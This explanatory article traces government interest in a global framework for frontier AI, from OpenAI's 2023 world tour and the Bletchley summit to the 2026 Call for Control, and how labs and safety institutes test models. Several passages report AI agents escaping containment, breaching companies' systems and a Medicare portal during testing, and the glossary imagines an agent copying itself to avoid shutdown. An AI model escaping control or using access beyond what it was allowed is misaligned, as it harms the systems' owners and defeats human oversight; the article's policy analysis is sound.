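# Government interest in a global framework for powerful AI, and the safety commitments of leading AI labs

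## What OpenAI said governments wanted in June 2023

On 29 June 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes the ChatGPT chatbot, published *Insights from global conversations* (2023), a short account of what governments around the world had told it about artificial intelligence (AI). The post followed a four-week trip in May and June on which the chief executive, Sam Altman, led a team to 25 cities on six continents. OpenAI said it had conversations in 22 countries. The team talked to users, software developers and the public, and met "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state".

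The post covers what those leaders wanted in one sentence. They wanted ongoing dialogue with the leading AI labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI that build the most capable AI models, and safety commitments from those labs. They also supported exploring a global framework to manage powerful future AI systems.

Dialogue requires little of either side, since officials and companies only have to keep talking and either can stop. Safety commitments place the burden on companies, because each one is a company's public promise to do something, or refrain from something, to limit the risks of its models. OpenAI reported that leaders wanted dialogue and commitments as "a key element of their approach", which leaves room for laws but doesn't refer to any.

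A global framework would put the burden on governments themselves. The phrase covers any standing arrangement among states on powerful AI, from shared technical standards to a treaty with an agency that sends inspectors. In OpenAI's account, leaders were "supportive of exploring" a framework, which is much weaker than agreeing to one. That description fits both a minister who would sign a treaty tomorrow and one who thinks the idea deserves a working group but will probably come to nothing. The post doesn't indicate how many of each Altman met.

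It also contains little follow-up on the framework. OpenAI then listed work it would now put more effort into, all of it related to commitments, including safety evaluation of models before release, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and ways of tracing AI-generated content. The closest it came to an international mechanism was a promise to foster a research community across borders that would get better at evaluating models.

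### The months before the trip

Fewer heads of state would have made time for Altman a year earlier, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT was a free "research preview" of a program that people could talk to in ordinary language. OpenAI (2022) said it could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises. Willison (2023) reproduced an account in which employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported that it reached a million users within five days.

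OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger successor to GPT-3.5, on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the new model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI admitted in the same post that GPT-4 still made up facts and made reasoning errors. It also wrote that it could forecast some measures of a model's performance before training it, but that other capabilities remained hard to predict. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the launch as another move in an increasingly heated contest among technology companies.

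Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, the letter said, and governments should impose one if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also called for new regulators and tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. By 5 May, around the time Altman set off, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

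The heads of the big labs had not signed the call for a pause, but on 30 May, during the tour, several of them signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement sounded more alarming than the call for a pause but asked for less. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Leaders from Meta had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

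The sentence proposed no measures, but the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the press release that reducing the risk would take global action, and he pointed to international cooperation against nuclear war as the model. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

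Meanwhile, the EU, the United States and Britain had no law in force written for models like GPT-4. The EU was closest to having one. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and members of the European Parliament were preparing to vote on a draft that included duties for generative AI. Quartz reported that the US government was largely relying on the industry to come up with its own safeguards. Britain had decided in March to split responsibility for regulating AI among its existing regulators, according to Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023).

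Regulators who wanted to act used the powers they already had, mostly over privacy. Italy's data protection authority had set OpenAI a deadline of 15 May to run a public information campaign about ChatGPT, and Japan's government issued guidance to the company on sensitive personal information. These privacy powers don't cover whether a future model might be too dangerous to release. With so little applicable law, it makes sense that officials would want to keep the companies talking and get promises from them, since both could happen in weeks.

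### How much weight the post can bear

OpenAI was summarising private meetings whose outcome mattered to its business. It attributed no view to any named policymaker, published no record of the talks and didn't say how many of its "dozens" had favoured a framework. It called what it heard "remarkably consistent", but was referring to a more general and unsurprising point, that leaders wanted the benefits of AI along with guardrails against its risks.

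The finding that leaders were open to a global framework suited OpenAI's own position. On 22 May, during the trip, Altman had proposed an international agency for AI far more capable than people. In the same weeks he suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if the AI Act proved too onerous, then took it back. Nussey and Bateman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination*, described the tour as partly an effort to influence regulation. Altman accepted the phrase "diplomatic mission" at an event in Seoul, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023). When the June post appeared, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights from their World Tour* described the trip as both sincere outreach and clever lobbying.

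OpenAI's account is more likely to be selective than made up. Politicians who agree to meet a visiting chief executive are probably friendlier than those who don't, and they have reasons to be polite. The company then chose which parts of dozens of conversations to include in one sentence.

OpenAI's sentence didn't explicitly mention binding domestic rules, which policymakers were discussing publicly, though "guardrails" may have been meant to include them. Newman, Miller and Hughes (2023), in *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators*, quoted Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who was steering the AI Act. Benifei accepted that catastrophic risks needed attention, but insisted that they must not get in the way of regulating "the AI that is here now". In Washington, Senator Richard Blumenthal thought the country might need a new agency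 for AI. Altman himself had asked the Senate for such an agency.

Critics outside government went further. Newman and colleagues also quoted Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who ran a consultancy that audits algorithms and argued that talk of science-fiction threats took up attention policymakers should have given to people AI was already harming. Emily Tucker of Georgetown University thought that Altman wanted to use regulation to preserve his industry's concentration of wealth and power. If they were right, a framework that dealt only with "powerful future AI systems" would benefit the companies because it would not cover their current products. OpenAI could reply that leaders had also raised the risks of existing technology, as the post records.

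UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is one decent check on OpenAI's account. The government published it on 24 May, the day the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. It covers much the same topics as OpenAI's sentence. The four men discussed voluntary actions that the labs were considering and "possible avenues for international collaboration" on safety and regulation, and the lab leaders agreed to work with the government. Sunak thought AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour.

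So at least one government, Britain's, had publicly supported roughly what OpenAI reported five weeks later, in language just as noncommittal about the international part. But Britain was keen to lead the international discussion, so it doesn't represent the other 21 countries well, and the three chief executives were parties to the statement. The statement supports OpenAI's account of what some leaders wanted, but not the claim, in a heading of the June post, that policymakers "everywhere" were deeply engaged.

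Altman's own impression was more optimistic than the post. In Tokyo on 12 June he told students that he had begun the trip "sceptical" that the world could cooperate in the short term to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity, but that with the trip nearly over he was "quite optimistic we can get it done". Nussey and Bateman noted that he gave no detail about the conversations behind this. His change of mind is some evidence that he had heard encouraging things, though an executive courting governments has reason to sound optimistic. When OpenAI wrote up its findings 17 days later, it used the weaker word "exploring", which is a safer guide to what governments wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still called for shared global standards, now with the United States in the lead.

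### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of task, so a chess program doesn't qualify however well it plays. GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but stopped being one as better models appeared, so a rule for "frontier models" applies to different models each year. A leading lab is a company that develops frontier models, like the three whose chief executives met Sunak. People in the field habitually call these companies "labs", though they are businesses that sell products.

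A company can drop a voluntary rule without breaking any law. The promises that leading labs made at the White House in July 2023 were voluntary. So are the Dumfries House Principles, which AI leaders launched in December 2026 and which do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The draft AI Act, by contrast, would have legally obliged developers of generative AI to disclose that content was machine-made and to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, most AI risk management was still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it compulsory.

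Independent evaluation means testing of a model's capabilities and safeguards by people whom the developer does not control. OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to attack GPT-4, and used their findings to make the model better at refusing harmful requests, such as those for help with dangerous chemicals. The experts' work was useful, but it wasn't independent, because OpenAI engaged them and ran the exercise. An evaluation would be independent if a government team tested the same model and reached its own conclusions.

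Such teams usually work in an AI safety institute, or AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026). At the time of Altman's tour, Britain had a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and the labs had agreed to cooperate with it.

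Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. For example, a company might order an AI agent to shut down after the agent has copied itself onto machines the company can't find. The signatories of the pause letter used the phrase for a much bigger worry, losing control of "our civilization". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term only when a system is outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems could not yet cause this, though they were improving in the relevant skills.

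OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities before developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control once it far exceeded human understanding.

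## Why governments wanted a shared framework, and how strongly

Governments that want an international framework for powerful AI usually reason from three premises: harms from powerful AI cross borders, development elsewhere may undercut the rules of a state that regulates alone, and governments will agree on rules more easily before the systems exist than afterwards. Someone could accept all three and still want only a modest framework, and critics have serious objections to each.

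### Harms that cross borders

In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained why his country had joined an international call for control of frontier models. He wrote that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards will require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands made the same argument in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), adding that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

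A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it over the internet in a hundred others. A criminal in any of them can use the model to attack a hospital's computers in another country. The hospital's government has no authority over the company and had no say in how carefully the company tested the model.

The incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 support the case for a shared framework less directly than they seem to. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access. OpenAI and Hugging Face are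 both based in the United States, so that attack was arguably a domestic matter, although the agents could have reached a company in another country just as easily.

Galdón-Clavell's complaint during Altman's tour, that future threats draw attention away from present harms, applies here too. In a declaration on AI, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures, called for urgent action on armed forces' premature use of commercial AI in weapons, mass surveillance and discrimination enabled by AI, and data centres' consumption of electricity and water. None of these problems depends on a future model, and a government can deal with much of this at home.

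Participants had the same argument at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that they disagreed about which risks should come first, but noted that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were not mutually exclusive. That is true in principle but a bit glib, because ministers have limited time. The EU's AI Act is better evidence that governments can do both, since it became law in 2024 and covers discriminatory hiring software as well as frontier models. The Elders' declaration isn't an argument against international rules either. The Elders wanted a more inclusive global dialogue on governing AI, and disagreed with the summit's hosts mainly about what to discuss.

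### Rules that stop at the border

If a country makes developers test their models for six months before release, its own companies bear the cost, while a rival abroad can release a similar model straight away. The country still faces most of the risk. British members of Parliament had this problem in mind in the autumn of 2026 when they began examining what international requirements would prevent a "race to the bottom", as Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported.

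The main objection is that good rules may spread without a treaty. Companies that want to sell in the EU's large, rich market follow its rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". Some European officials think it could happen with AI. António Costa, president of the European Council, argued in November 2026 that experience with the AI Act allows the EU to help shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, went further when 400 scientists from 34 countries asked in October for an international oversight body. She replied that the AI Act already gave the EU enough instruments to deal with the risks of uncontrolled AI systems,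 according to Heute's *400 KI-Forscher fordern strenge Regulierung*.

The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. It is weakest for a model that a lab uses only internally or hasn't released yet, and the summer's break-ins happened during testing. European regulators also have little power over a model that another government keeps out of Europe. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered that foreign nationals be kept from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took the models offline to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

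So the objection is strong for ordinary commercial AI but weak for the models that worry governments most. Virkkunen's own institution, the Commission, hasn't been consistent about it. About three weeks before she called the AI Act sufficient, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed an appeal to explore a new international institution.

### Agreeing early

Before a system exists, nobody knows which country will own it, so limiting it doesn't require any government to give up a lead. Once a company is earning billions from the system and an army relies on it, a government would lose something valuable by accepting the same limit, and it can refuse. Participants at Bletchley thought they had "a narrow window" for decisive action because developers would release considerably more powerful models the next year.

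The drawback of writing rules early is having to guess what the technology will look like. The European Commission, for example, organised its April 2021 draft of the AI Act around particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or scoring credit, and included no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators could add such duties only because the draft was still going through Parliament. A treaty with the same gap would have been much harder to amend once states had ratified it.

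In May 2024 a group of leading AI experts proposed a way round this: governments should pass requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances fast and relax if progress slows (University of Oxford, 2024). Legislators would then have to decide what triggers a requirement, but would not have to predict when that will happen. This helps, but most of the guesswork remains, because somebody still has to choose what to measure, and a badly chosen measure will miss the danger just as a badly chosen rule would.

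The premise that governments agree more easily early on is hard to test. The United States and China both signed the November 2023 declaration on AI safety, and neither signed the main appeal of September 2026. This fits the premise, but the appeal's demands are much greater than the declaration's, which would explain the missing signatures just as well.

### Four levels of wanting something

Politicians claim to want many things, so it helps to look at what a government has given up for a shared framework. Voicing concern takes only a speech. Signing a declaration commits the government a little more, since critics can quote the text back at it later, but creates no legal duty. Spending money and assigning staff leaves less of both for other work. Accepting a rule that binds its own companies is the biggest sacrifice of the four, because those companies employ voters, pay taxes and may lose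 customers to foreign rivals that don't have to follow the rule.

Governments don't necessarily move up this scale in order. Britain has a well-funded institute for testing frontier models but did not sign the September 2026 appeal. The same commitment can also be harder for some governments than others. A strict rule for frontier developers would place almost no burden on Iceland, which has no leading lab, but could place a heavy one on the United States. Funding a national testing team doesn't commit a government to a global framework, though a framework would be hard to run without people who can test models.

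### 2023: speeches, a declaration and a little money

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was an early supporter of an international AI agency. In June 2023 he said he favoured the idea of one inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. He acknowledged that only the UN's member states could create such an agency.

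On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it and argued that AI would affect every country. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body, and now suggested the agencies for civil aviation and climate science as models alongside the IAEA. Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. The Council adopted no resolution. All of this counts as voiced concern, and Guterres could give his support easily because he has no companies to regulate and no parliament to persuade.

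The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November was the first major advance. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed it, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and that many of AI's risks are international by nature and best dealt with through cooperation. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in light of it, while accepting that countries might take different approaches.

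It was a remarkable list of names under a text that obliged nobody to do anything in particular. But the declaration was the most that all of them would sign, not the most that any of them wanted. The British chair's summary records bolder ideas that participants put off to later meetings:

- Several thought that governments would have to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law or regulation in due course.
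- Some suggested that developers should in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it, with a presumption of danger until they did.
- Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its operators.

The chair didn't attribute these ideas to anyone, and the roughly 150 people present included company executives, academics and campaigners as well as ministers. So the summary is good evidence that people raised these ideas, but it doesn't reliably show which governments held them. Participants did agree on a need for common international standards that scientists could measure, though many thought national rules needn't be uniform.

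Some governments then committed money to national AI safety institutes. Britain turned its £100 million taskforce into what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute, and a number of countries and companies at Bletchley agreed to a plan for testing new models before release. In the spring of 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for an American institute, and Canada announced C$50 million for its own. For comparison, Altman had put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. The institutes' budgets were large for a research team but small for a government.

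Many governments at the Bletchley summit cared about access to AI at least as much as about its dangers. Participants pointed out that developing countries may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. Britain and its partners announced £80 million at the summit for AI work in Africa.

### Paris and New Delhi

The declarations from two more large summits are useful evidence of how strongly governments wanted a shared framework. At one, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

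Their reasons were nearly opposite. The British government stayed out partly because it found the text too thin. It complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with the harder questions of national security. The US government disliked regulation in general, and its vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that too much of it could kill the industry. Counting signatures to measure enthusiasm for a framework would miss this difference.

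In February 2026 more than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi. The declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits and relied on voluntary, non-binding initiatives. The United States therefore probably rejoined more because of what the declaration left out than because it wanted international rules more than before.

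By June the discussion had become more urgent and more focused on access. At a summit in Evian, leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, pledged closer coordination on frontier AI. They told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The American order on Anthropic's models was only days old, and the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use the models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, urged the democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and said in the same appearance that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

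### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the UN in New York (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories noted that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. They insisted that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

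They made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
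3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification (checking that parties keep to what they agreed), and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning agreed levels of dangerous ability.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch: the prime ministers of Norway, Finland, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain; the presidents of Finland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova and South Africa; Germany's chancellor; the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates; and the president of the European Commission. Because two were from Finland, they represent 20 countries and the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the same count, though some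 newspapers reported 21 countries.

Which countries were missing from the Call matters more than the exact number of signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, though all six had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models. Only ten of the 28 Bletchley countries were on the Call at its launch, and the other ten signatories hadn't signed at Bletchley.

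The Call's wording is firmer than in 2023 but still weak in places. Three years after OpenAI's post, the strongest verb the 20 signatories could agree on for a new institution was still "explore", although they were much more specific about what it would do. The Call isn't binding, doesn't create an agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation (Hindustan Times, 2026).

The first demand, for mandatory testing, is also odd, but for a different reason. The signatories addressed it to companies, and a company can make testing mandatory only for itself. Only a legislature can do that for a whole industry, and no leader who signed the Call promised to propose such a law. The signatories also didn't ask outright for a slowdown, although Støre said at the launch that development must go at a pace that lets people keep control. The Call is therefore a clear case of signing a declaration,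 the second-weakest form of interest on the scale.

Guterres welcomed it the same day and urged member states to explore the institution, according to WAM (2026).

Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to join them. Jones suspected that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because Britain's AI Security Institute gets special access to American models. Burnham preferred to be an "honest broker" who could talk to Washington, Brussels and Beijing, and wanted to negotiate a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Britain may achieve more as a broker than as the 21st signatory. But a government that only wanted to avoid annoying the United States would give the same explanation, and nobody will be able to tell which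 is true until the G20 meets.

Nine more countries had added their names by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, bringing the total to 29 by Finland's method of counting. Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. Støre reported a consensus that governments couldn't ignore the warnings, and experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Wong suggested starting with a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses that harmed nobody, as airlines already do. Providing experts' time would require very little government spending, and a pilot would require slightly more.

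### November and December 2026

Macron, whose country had been missing in September, gathered about 50 leaders, researchers and executives by video on 9 November to discuss what became the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six states signed it. France was the only one that hadn't already signed the Call for Control; the others were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, but their countries didn't sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchange on assessing risks and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

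The Paris text goes further than the Call for Control in two respects. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it alongside the governments, and the signatories committed to take action themselves. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. If the six governments wrote such standards into law, they would be at the top of the scale. But the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the United States, China, Google and Meta.

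Other governments took smaller steps. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore closer work between their AI bodies on security, testing and evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers military uses of AI and shared computing infrastructure. Finland and Estonia wrote to their EU partners before a leaders' meeting in Dublin on 13 November, asking for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reported that Hungary had pushed for national contact points to use if a company lost control of a model.

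Far more money is going into building AI than into controlling it. After the Dublin meeting, von der Leyen said Europe was mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", which are large AI computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. She said Europe needed to invest at least €500 billion to achieve "tech sovereignty". In Paris on 3 December, Macron and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, announced that eight big European companies would work together to speed up the continent's AI development. "We can win this race and we want to win this race," Macron said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Stubb was in the audience. In September he had said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice.

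Comparing these budgets with those of the safety institutes is a little unfair, because computing centres cost much more than evaluation teams. The two aims also don't have to conflict. Finland and Estonia argued in their letter that having its own frontier models would give Europe influence over AI's future, and countries with nothing to contribute do tend to have little say in negotiations. Still, most of these governments would presumably dislike a framework that slowed down their new national champions, and they haven't yet had to choose between the two.

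Very few governments have accepted a rule that binds their own companies. The EU has, with the AI Act, and its member states include France, home to Mistral, one of Europe's most prominent AI developers. This is evidence that the EU wanted frontier rules, though most of the companies that bear the burden are American. The nearest international equivalent is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed it. But the convention is not specifically about dangerous frontier models, and it leaves each state a lot of choice in how to apply it to private companies.

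### What the public wanted

Elected governments also respond to voters, and international surveys find a lot of support for regulation. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025, and 70% said AI needed regulating. Roughly three-quarters wanted regulation to include international laws, slightly more than wanted regulation by their own government.

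The researchers didn't ask people whether they would accept slower medical research or a weaker national industry in return, and someone worried about faked videos could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The results show that a leader who signs something like the Call for Control is unlikely to meet much public opposition, but they don't show that voters would reward a leader for signing or that they rank the issue anywhere near wages or housing.

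Low public trust in the United States and China may make a global framework harder to build, since those are the two countries it most needs to include. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, more than 28,000 of them outside the United States, how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the EU, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

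## What ongoing dialogue between governments and labs involves

The argument for dialogue is that labs know things about their models that governments don't. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In between, its staff could study the model, but few people outside the company knew what it could do. Lawmakers without that knowledge may regulate the wrong thing. For example, a law that regulated only the release of models would not have addressed the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing.

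Economists call this problem information asymmetry, where one party knows something that the other needs in order to decide well. Labs admit it exists. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave it as a reason for letting outsiders in, saying the company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic added that it couldn't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Someone therefore has to examine that information on the public's behalf.

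People use the word "dialogue" for at least three ways of narrowing the gap:

- Officials and executives can meet for consultation. A government then learns what the companies think, want and plan, so far as they choose to tell it.
- Government evaluators can have standing access to models, ideally before release. They learn what a particular model can do and how easily someone can get round its safeguards.
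- A company can be under a duty to report incidents. The government then learns what models have done outside the tests, including things no tester thought to look for.

Consultation is the cheapest of these and the most common. OpenAI's account of what governments wanted in June 2023 came entirely out of it.

### Meetings with executives

On 17 June 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at Evian, in the French Alps. According to Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026), it was the first time the heads of the biggest labs had formally sat at the leaders' table. The heads of smaller developers also attended, including those of Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Sakana AI of Japan. Boston 25 News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* reported that the official theme was the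 "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. OpenAI's head of global affairs said the agenda also included frontier risks in cybersecurity and biology.

The lunch was closed to the press, but an Axios reporter confirmed some of the remarks in an account that Ya Libnan republished as *New global order* (2026). Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He wanted an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. Hassabis also wanted a standards body, but a US-led one that worked closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders not to split over the rollout of advanced AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, stressed the need to depend less on a handful of providers, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*.

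The leaders therefore learned where the companies stood, including that Altman and Hassabis described the leadership of a new body differently. None of these accounts describes an executive telling them anything about an unreleased model. That was unlikely anyway, because three competitors were in the room and would have been revealing secrets to each other. Altman's one-to-one meetings with heads of state were a better opportunity to share such information. In those meetings, he repeatedly heard that countries wanted the AI companies to be dependable partners. That concern was understandable in the week after Anthropic had taken its best models offline, but it is more a customer's concern than a regulator's.

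Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* noted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already briefed the Council at its first meeting on AI in July 2023, but the speakers this time were more senior. One advantage of such a briefing over a G7 lunch is that it reaches governments that no American lab would give access to its models, including those of China and Russia. For the same reason, no executive will reveal much there. The Council's members can ask questions but can't inspect anything, and the speakers take on no obligation by appearing.

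### Testing by government institutes

Early on, Britain sought more than talks with AI labs. In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government access to their models for research and safety, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is ‘Optimistic’ He Can Get the AI Laws He Wants*. He hoped this would help officials build better evaluations.

The testing plan agreed at Bletchley on 2 November 2023 extended the idea to more countries and companies. The participating countries committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led evaluation and safety research. Companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation and testing of their next models. The UK Government also welcomed commitments from companies at the summit to work with its new institute on testing models before release. The summary of the plan doesn't set out how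 long testers would get, which parts of a system they could examine, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

Disagreements began within months. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let Britain's institute test models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. One difficulty was that companies didn't want to repeat the testing for every country that set up an institute.

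In August 2024 the US institute announced written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. Later that year, the American and British institutes used such access to jointly test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources had been limited. In 2025 Google told TIME magazine that it had given Britain's institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after release, and about 60 British parliamentarians protested.

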